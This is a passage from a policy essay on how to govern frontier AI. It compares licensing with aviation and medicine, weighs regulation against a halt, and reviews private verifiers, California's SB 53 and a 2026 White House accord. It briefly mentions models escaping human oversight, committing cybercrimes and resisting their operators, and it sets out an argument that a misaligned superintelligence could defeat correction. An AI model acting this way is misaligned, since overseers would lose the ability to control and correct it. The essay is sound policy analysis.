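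They also wanted mandatory independent evaluation, with more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They argued that models had recently escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and that voluntary access lets evaluators see only what companies allow. The letter doesn't say whether the evaluators should work for the government. Someone could accept both demands and still prefer private inspectors, as long as the government wrote the standards those inspectors applied.

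The third demand was for a federal floor, a minimum that states could exceed. The signatories feared Congress would replace strong state laws with a weaker national one. In June 2026 a draft by Reps. Obernolte and Trahan had proposed to override state laws on model development for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that states had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

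By December, the coalition had done best on this last point, since all three federal bills were consistent with it. It had done worse on binding standards, which the revised FRONTIER Act still lacked.

### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Supporters of public rules often point out that a company may not sell a new airliner or medicine, or run a nuclear reactor, just because it thinks the product or reactor is safe. Anderljung and colleagues cite air travel, drug manufacturing and power generation as precedents for licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval scheme for frontier AI that borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft factories and from the clinical trials that the Food and Drug Administration requires.

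Requiring approval before use produces evidence that might not otherwise exist. A drug company pays for large controlled trials because it can't sell the drug without them. If the trials go badly, the drug stays off the market, and few people have taken it. Approval also gives the regulator continuing power over the company, which has to report problems and can lose its permission to sell the drug.

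*Certified Safe* supports the comparison by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people, and excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had approved that plane after delegating much of the checking to Boeing. Flying is still very safe, but accident investigation, pilot training and air traffic control are part of the reason.

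| Product | What a developer has to show before use | What a regulator can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | That a failure which would bring it down is extremely improbable, roughly one in a billion flight hours | Ground every aircraft of that type |
| Medicine | That its benefits outweigh its harms, in controlled trials on patients | Withdraw it from sale |
| Nuclear reactor | That it can withstand a set of analysed accidents; US regulators also use a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years | Order it to shut down |
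| Frontier model | Nothing comparable, because no agreed test exists | Order the developer to switch it off, which doesn't affect copies held by others |

The lack of an agreed test is the most serious difference. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part will fail because they have long records of similar parts. Nobody has such records for models helping terrorists or resisting their operators. Testing before release also misses some of a model's abilities. Amodei said in 2023, in a remark that Anderljung and colleagues quote, that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. A regulator could respond by approving release in stages, as drug trials move from a few volunteers to thousands of patients. That would help with ordinary faults, but less with an ability that does catastrophic harm the first time someone uses it.

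AI also changes faster than drugs do. An approved pill contains the same compound years later, but developers keep updating their models, and users connect them to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a lighter risk assessment every three months or so, and another before each large update. If a regulator took a year to approve each model, the developer would often have replaced it before the review ended.

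Model weights can be copied at almost no cost, so recalling a released model may be impossible. This weakens the comparison with medicines but strengthens the case for control before release. The US rules on dangerous pathogens, which Anderljung and colleagues also mention, may be a better precedent. Most people who hold certain pathogens and toxins must register with the government, pass security assessments and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to protect its weights against theft from the start of training.

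Nuclear power is an awkward precedent for advocates of binding safety rules, because it is also Andreessen's main example of the harm done by precaution. An AI regulator that was blamed for accidents but rarely for delays could be tempted to refuse approval too often.

### Regulated development or a halt

The safety side is divided over whether anyone should be building more powerful models at all.

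Supporters of regulated development think that frontier AI will do a great deal of good and that its risks are manageable if someone checks each step. Amodei, for example, has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anderljung and colleagues also take this view, and they expect safe frontier models to help society defend itself against dangerous ones. On this view, a regulator should stop models that fail its tests and allow the rest.

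Others want a halt, at least to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, argues that nobody should try to build superintelligence without both scientific consensus on its safety and the public's consent. Research could produce that consensus, but even a perfect safety test wouldn't replace public consent, which is a matter of political legitimacy.

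The technical argument for a halt is best known from a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and can't reliably choose what goals a system ends up with.
2. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could defeat any human attempt to correct it.
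3. So the first serious failure could also be the last.
4. Nobody yet knows how to show that such a system is safe.
5. So governments should forbid everyone to build one.

If step 4 is right, a licensing agency for superintelligence would have no basis for granting a licence. Those who prefer regulation can reply that the agency doesn't have to license superintelligence yet. The next model may be only somewhat more capable than the last, and a regulator can refuse permission once there is too little evidence that a model would be safe. Supporters of a halt doubt that anyone will recognise that moment. They can cite the unexpected abilities that Anderljung and colleagues describe, because if a dangerous ability can appear between one model and the next, an unsafe model may look much like the safe one before it. This seems to be their main disagreement, and tests that reliably predicted a model's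 abilities before training would do a lot to settle it.

A halt is also harder to enforce than regulation, because it fails if one capable country ignores it. Regulation has the same problem in a milder form. Seventeen senators have urged President Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. An agreement to stop would probably need much more intrusive inspection than an agreement on standards, because a country could gain so much by cheating.

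The two groups still often work together in Washington. MIRI's Malo Bourgon signed the September letter, which asked for rules rather than a halt. For someone who wants a halt, a regulator that can refuse permission is at least a first step.

### What critics think self-regulation has produced

Anthropic is a useful test of self-regulation because it has presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

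*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Center's three charges against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic presents its work on self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, while warning that such systems could escape human control. The second is that in February 2026 it dropped the promises in its safety framework to pause even if its rivals did not. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

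The dropped promise is most relevant to self-regulation, because Anthropic both wrote the commitment and removed it when keeping it might have become expensive. A regulator's standard would have stayed in force until the regulator changed it, presumably after hearing from people outside the company.

The lobbying charge is more disputed. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

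The statement is evidence of what a wide range of critics believe, but it doesn't call for any law or regulation. The signatories include the heads of groups that want a halt, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist e/acc movement and presumably objects to something other than a lack of regulation.

Comparisons between companies may be better evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If the grades are roughly right, self-regulation leaves a wide gap between the more careful developers and the rest, and the public is exposed to all of them. But Mistral, which came last, is based in the European Union, where the rules are strictest, so a law alone isn't enough. The institute also campaigns for regulation, and Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities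 grow*, 2026) that the index's method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

### Writing rules before the science is settled

A common objection is that nobody can write good safety standards yet. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) argues that science comes first, and that policy that tries to predict science can cause "confusion or worse". Congress began regulating the railways in 1887, after decades of experience with them. Anderljung and colleagues concede part of this objection. In 2023 they found no comprehensive set of tests on which to base standards and warned that premature rules could lock in bad practices.

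Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They point out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s also called for more evidence, and that this delayed regulation for years. They propose that AI regulation should first aim to produce the evidence, and list 15 goals for doing so. This is a strong reply because developers hold much of the relevant information, so if government waits for proof but can't demand test results, the companies it might regulate control how long it waits.

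A law can also impose a duty without prescribing a technical method. It can set an outcome, such as keeping the chance of a catastrophe below some level, and let the developer decide how to achieve it. Or it can require a process, such as testing for specified dangers and showing the results to an outsider. The Senate draft of September 2026 took a third route, a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could have asked developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The standard for reasonable steps would change as researchers learned more.

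*From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that regulators start with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as good practice becomes clear. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have something similar in mind. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

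These replies work better for some duties than for others. Government can require tests, security measures and incident reports now, because it can check whether a company has complied without a complete theory of AI safety. A limit on the probability of catastrophe is much harder to apply while nobody can measure that probability. Flexible duties also give officials more discretion, which is what accelerationists fear most about a regulator. A developer that disagreed with an official about what was "reasonable" might win in court, but perhaps only after its competitors had released the next generation of models.

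## The case for private verifiers under public supervision

Some people think government should decide how safe frontier AI must be but doubt that officials can write or check the detailed rules. They propose that government set the goal and license private bodies, which would compete to work out the technical requirements and inspect developers against them. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on a version of this idea, and OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic have each proposed some role for private verifiers.

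### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They give the full argument in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they updated for a law journal in 2026. They think governments lack the technical skill to turn broad aims into tests. The usual remedy is to leave the details to industry standards bodies, but then company engineers make choices about fairness and acceptable risk that voters should control. Outsiders also can't easily get access to the resulting standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

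Their alternative would work like this:

1. Government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
2. Companies and nonprofits apply to become private regulators, and government licenses those that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer in the field must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.
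4. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the developer and penalises violations. Its authority comes partly from the contract and partly from government.
5. Government audits the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Developers pay fees for the inspections, while taxpayers still pay for supervising the private regulators. In theory, these regulators compete only on cost and efficiency, because each must achieve the same outcome to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark think far too little money goes into testing AI, and they hope the fees will attract investors and engineers to the business.

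Their example for frontier models is the risk that terrorists use one to make a biological weapon. Government would set a date by which each developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what harmful help it will give. A panel of experts would license companies whose testing justified "high confidence" that a model didn't make such weapons easier to produce. At first the panel would have to judge for itself what "high confidence" meant, but it could add more specific measures as the science improved.

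A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. A developer that met its requirements could then sell in all of them, though each government could set its own goals. Hadfield and Clark consider this more realistic than a common rulebook, and point to an effort to harmonise rules on medical devices that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years.

### Ball's opt-in version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a variant of Hadfield and Clark's scheme that developers could choose not to join. Ball acknowledges a large debt to their work.

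A legislature would first create a commission. At the federal level, it would include the heads of science and technology agencies and appointees of Congress and the president. The commission would license private bodies with technical and legal credibility and independence from industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit each developer annually. Ball expects private money, including philanthropy, to fund these bodies.

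In return, a certified developer would get a safe harbour from some lawsuits. If a customer misused its model to hurt somebody, the victim couldn't sue the developer under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which don't have to compensate the victims of a fraudster who used the phone. The developer would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during internal testing, and for breaches of consumer protection or civil rights statutes.

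Ball would accept a shield that weakened or ended above some level of harm, and he suggests $500 million in property damage as a possible limit. This would change the scheme a good deal, because statutes commonly define catastrophic risk as starting at $1 billion. The full shield would cover ordinary misuse, but protection would be much weaker or absent for the disasters that frontier laws mainly address.

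A private body could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its standards. If the body was negligent, for instance by ignoring violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection at once. Suppose developers A and B both choose the most lenient body. If B's model then does serious harm and the commission revokes the body's licence for negligence, A loses its protection too, so A has a reason to avoid lenient bodies from the start. But there are only about five leading American developers. If two or three of them used the same body, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits, and the commission might hesitate to do so.

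Ball also leaves less for the public to decide. Hadfield and Clark would have government set the required outcome before it licensed anyone. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies would write the standards, and the commission would mainly judge whether they were competent to apply them. He suggests lawmakers could add numerical targets later, when they have data on real harms. Because joining is optional, a developer that doesn't fear lawsuits could ignore the system.

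### Why not use a public agency?

The first reason is that government has trouble building the necessary expertise. It pays less than AI companies, hires slowly and tends to adopt new technology late. Congress may also underfund an agency that both parties support. Ball gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips with too little money and outdated computer systems. But he concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes managed to hire able people, and Hadfield and Clark accept that government would need its own experts to judge the private ones.

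The saving in public staff would also be small for frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark imagine officials supervising five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Frontier AI has about five developers, so there could be as many regulators as companies. The Institute for Security and Technology compares frontier AI with FedRAMP, the federal programme that uses private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many for officials to check. It says, though, that frontier testing could reach a similar volume if developers keep releasing more versions and using more models internally.

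Advocates also expect private bodies to revise rules faster. A US agency that wants to change a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision. A private body could replace an outdated test within days, and rival bodies could try different methods, including using AI to monitor AI. But public consultation gives outsiders a chance to object when a rule starts to favour the companies it covers.

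Governments can sometimes write detailed tests quickly, too. Hadfield and Clark describe how China's standards agency turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical requirements. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Nobody yet knows how these tests affect the models' quality or cost, and China's one-party government faces fewer constraints than a democratic one. Still, the example weakens the claim that public bodies can't produce precise rules for AI.

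Ball's other reason is political. He worries that a single regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and the media. They could press it for rules that protect their jobs, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI's advice. Under his scheme, the commission would assess applicants only on technical competence and would have no broad power to make rules.

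The case for private verifiers probably gained support after the White House forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Lori Trahan's office collected reactions to the FRONTIER Act in *What They're Saying*, where Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment calls outside evaluation a good way to build capacity quickly "beyond exec branch scrambles". A private verifier could make it harder for an official to invent a safety objection to one company's model. But political pressure could still reach the verifier through whoever controls its licence.

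Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to have more say over AI because company managers now make many of the important choices, whereas Ball wants to keep politics at a distance. Hadfield and Clark's argument supports detailed public goals and compulsory membership, while Ball's supports a commission with narrow powers.

### Fathom's campaign

Fathom, the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman runs, has done the most to turn the idea into law. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

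Its largest success so far is California's SB 813. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, the group that proposed it. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*, published before Newsom signed the bill, described its framework as voluntary. The companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered people from conducting certain AI audits from January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

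Other states have moved more cautiously. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia's legislature had voted 84–14 and 40–0 for a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* set a deadline of 1 November for the study's report and required it to consider a licensing scheme if it recommended using IVOs. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom. These measures show that the idea appeals to legislators, but they are too new to show whether IVOs make AI safer.

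Fathom has a conflict of interest on that question, because its influence will grow if governments adopt the design it promotes. Clark's is more direct, because Anthropic would be one of the companies inspected.

### What OpenAI and Amodei would accept

OpenAI and Amodei published their proposals eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* is a blueprint for a federal law, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises a legislative proposal from Anthropic. The table compares the duties the two proposals would place on developers if Congress enacted them.

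| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Must a model undergo testing before release? | Yes, for the most capable models, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise | Yes, above a threshold of computing power |
| Who tests it? | CAISI | A government agency, or private bodies that government authorises and inspects |
| What if the result is bad? | The developer may release the model, but must publish the findings and its response | Government may block or reverse the release |
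| What else would private bodies do? | Audit large developers every year, and carry out periodic technical assessments with CAISI's certification | Nothing further that the essay makes compulsory |

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer would have to take the test but wouldn't have to act on the result. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension instead. It also notes that the yearly audit would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public reports were complete.

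Other parts of the blueprint state aims but give few details. OpenAI favours grants to new assessment organisations and urgent work on measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It also says the law should not give developers "blanket safe harbors". That seems to rule out the broad shield Ball offers, even though OpenAI would benefit from one. But the blueprint doesn't specify how much care a developer must take to avoid liability.

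OpenAI has been more guarded about the states' role. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company's July policy statement, argues that states shouldn't carry out "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could do better. But in September OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405, Xinhua reported. The two positions are consistent if California only designates and registers the reviewers and leaves the technical work to them.

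Unlike OpenAI, Amodei would let government stop a frontier model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that made those dangers worse. He also asks for safeguards against political favouritism. He compares frontier models to aircraft and would accept a public agency modelled on the FAA instead of private verifiers. On who may stop a model, he is therefore closer to supporters of binding public rules than to Ball.

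Publishing a proposal does not commit either company to follow it before Congress acts. While lobbying in the autumn, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that critics thought weak, which is a reason to judge developers by the legislation they support as well as by their essays.

### Competing by being lenient

The main objection to private verifiers is that developers would choose and pay them. A lenient verifier takes up less of its clients' time and requires fewer changes to their products, so a strict one could lose business. If several verifiers respond by relaxing their tests, competition makes oversight worse.

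Hadfield and Clark's main protection against lenient verifiers is the minimum outcome that government sets. A verifier can't profit from leniency for long if government sees its clients causing more harm and revokes its licence. This could work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for officials to compare one verifier's clients with another's. It works much less well for catastrophes, because they are rare. Suppose a careless verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careful verifier's clients have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the careless verifier would still have a clean record about 95% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the careful one. Officials could hardly tell them apart by results. They would have to judge the quality of the testing, which takes expertise that government supposedly lacks.

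Conflict-of-interest rules would reduce verifiers' personal ties to AI companies, but verifiers would still depend on their clients' fees. Ball suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off verifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. The Institute for Security and Technology mentions rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. These measures address the dependence on fees more directly, but they also remove much of the competition for clients that is supposed to make private regulation efficient.

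Hadfield and Clark would also limit each verifier's market share and make it easier for developers to switch verifiers, so that no single firm dominates. But a developer could use easy switching to leave a verifier that had found a serious problem. A rule that any new verifier must see its predecessor's findings might reduce that risk.

Government might check verifiers better by testing some of the models they had passed. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, with officials trying to break into systems that a private regulator had approved. If CAISI repeatedly found dangerous abilities that a verifier had missed, it could act before anyone was hurt. This would require a skilled public team, though a smaller one than testing every model would.

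Hadfield and Clark don't think any of these safeguards can replace a government that is willing to use its powers. They cite the FAA's underfunded supervision of Boeing and the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for their errors. They also warn that legislators might go too far the other way after a disaster and dictate the technical details themselves. Developers who expected this would have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator.

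## Do disclosure laws and company promises bind developers?

Licensed private verifiers are still mostly a proposal. In 2026, frontier developers in the United States worked under state disclosure laws and their own promises. Both let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but a disclosure law also legally requires the developer to publish that decision and keep to it. California's SB 53 has the longest record of the state disclosure laws, at less than a year.

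### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations, and puts most of the duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a large developer has to produce:

- A safety framework on its website. It must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
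- A transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.
- A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This goes to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
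- A report of any critical safety incident, to the same office, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Frontier developers with less revenue must provide the incident reports and a much shorter transparency report, which covers basics such as the release date and intended uses.

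SB 53 doesn't specify how safe a model must be. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore publish a lax framework and comply with it. But a large developer that breaks its published framework violates state law. Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

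Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest of the large developers, that is less than a day's revenue. One fine would matter little to a company that stood to lose weeks of sales by delaying a model, though it might care more about the publicity and what a lawsuit would uncover.

The Act also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The Act does not protect employees who go to the press. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting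 channel and share its contents with their directors every quarter. These provisions do not cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety role, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's design but give developers less time to report incidents and set higher penalties for repeat violations, as the Future of Privacy Forum found. Both also require large developers to file ownership information with the state and keep it current. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them.

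| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | Similar, plus ownership filings | Similar, plus ownership filings and outside audits | Documentation and a summary of training data; for models with systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction and security |
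| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Passed in 2026; awaiting the governor's signature in June | Duties from August 2025; power to fine from August 2026 |
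| Enforcement so far | No known penalty | None yet possible | None known | No known fine |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, which is large enough to affect a decision about a release. The Commission has had the power to impose it only since August 2026, so developers' conduct before then is little evidence of whether the fine deters them.

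The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). In September, the group said OpenAI had released newer models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026). No court has ruled on either allegation.

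California sued OpenAI in November, but mainly under older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. The unfair competition statute caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. However, the state can also use these laws to ask a court to order changes to how the company works and the surrender of profits, neither of which is available under SB 53's penalty clause.

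### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. Its slogan was "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explain the idea as a way to start regulating before the science is settled. The state should:

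1. let developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices;
2. make them disclose those practices and the evidence behind them;
3. give public bodies the means to check the claims;
4. use what it learns to write better rules.

The third step is by far the weakest in SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the Act gives it no inspectors and no routine access to a developer's records. A developer must publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but the Act does not require it to use any.

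Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a critical first step but say California also needs more organisations able to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents to government, and a response to recursive self-improvement. California began to address the first need in September, when Newsom signed the two laws on certifying and registering evaluators. The quality of such outside checks depends on the evaluators' access and independence.

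SB 53 is harder to apply to recursive self-improvement. Developers publish transparency reports when they release a model, but a self-improving system could do most of its work before anyone outside the company used it. Only the framework's provisions on internal use and the confidential summaries would cover that work. Even if a developer sent its summary every three months, it could replace a model before the state read about it.

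California also has to decide how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports are urgent. The people who know most about this often move between the state and the industry. Since the Carnegie report was finished, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Such moves can bring expertise into government, but they also risk regulatory capture.

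Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature accepted only a narrow version, which lets the Office of Emergency Services allow a developer to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least about as strict.

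### The White House accord

In late September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding."

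The commitment had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

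These deadlines are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December without giving it anything to examine, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company also sets its own minimum standards. Still, unlike the September text, the dates make it possible to check whether a company has taken the first steps.

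The accord could gain legal force indirectly. If a large developer writes its new controls into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue it for ignoring them. A company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments might also violate laws against deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission usually enforces at the federal level. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

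Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". Some historical evidence supports starting with a voluntary promise. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, examined fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to bank supervision, and found that almost every one began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Bank supervision, for example, began by agreement among the banks and later became law. But a list of remembered mechanisms tends to omit voluntary rules that failed, so it can't show how often a promise like this one leads to anything firmer.

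### When a company changes its promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its rivals continued. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the world ends up no safer.

The argument may well be right, but Anthropic could have raised it just as easily when it made the promise. A unilateral commitment matters only when rivals carry on, which is also when it is hardest to keep. Anthropic removed the commitment before any publicly known case in which it required a pause, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it under pressure.

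SB 53 was already in force by then, and it didn't prevent the change. A large developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It therefore risks a penalty if it breaks a promise secretly, but it can withdraw one openly with little consequence. The law may even discourage firm promises. A careful lawyer will recommend "we will consider pausing" over "we will pause", because the firmer wording could lead to a penalty and the weaker wording almost certainly couldn't.

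The published framework still has some use. Because both versions were public, critics could identify exactly what Anthropic had removed, and the change later became one of the main charges against the company in the Center for AI Safety's statement. This harmed Anthropic's reputation, but the company evidently thought the harm was worth accepting.

### Boards and trusts

A company would find it harder to drop a promise if someone other than its chief executive had to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic set up unusual governance structures partly for this reason.

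OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. The board had the legal power to overrule management, but the company's employees and its largest investor could make that power unusable.

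OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and a safety committee can halt a model's release. At the time of the reorganisation, the two boards had mostly the same members, and the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company. The Foundation's charitable funds therefore grow when the company does well, which gives the Foundation a financial reason not to slow the company down.

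Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trust would eventually elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust. Anthropic still removed the pause commitment, so the trustees either agreed or didn't prevent it.

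Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging such arrangements by whether a company names the person who can stop a model, gives the date that person's power began, publishes figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and shows that somebody has used or tested the power to stop a model. They value an honest admission that nobody has yet used the power over a description of the company's procedures. By that standard, the board committees in the White House accord are incomplete, because they have an approximate date for a meeting and a duty to review compliance but no stated power to stop anything.

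A power over releases may also come too late, as the events of that summer showed.

### What the 2026 incidents tested

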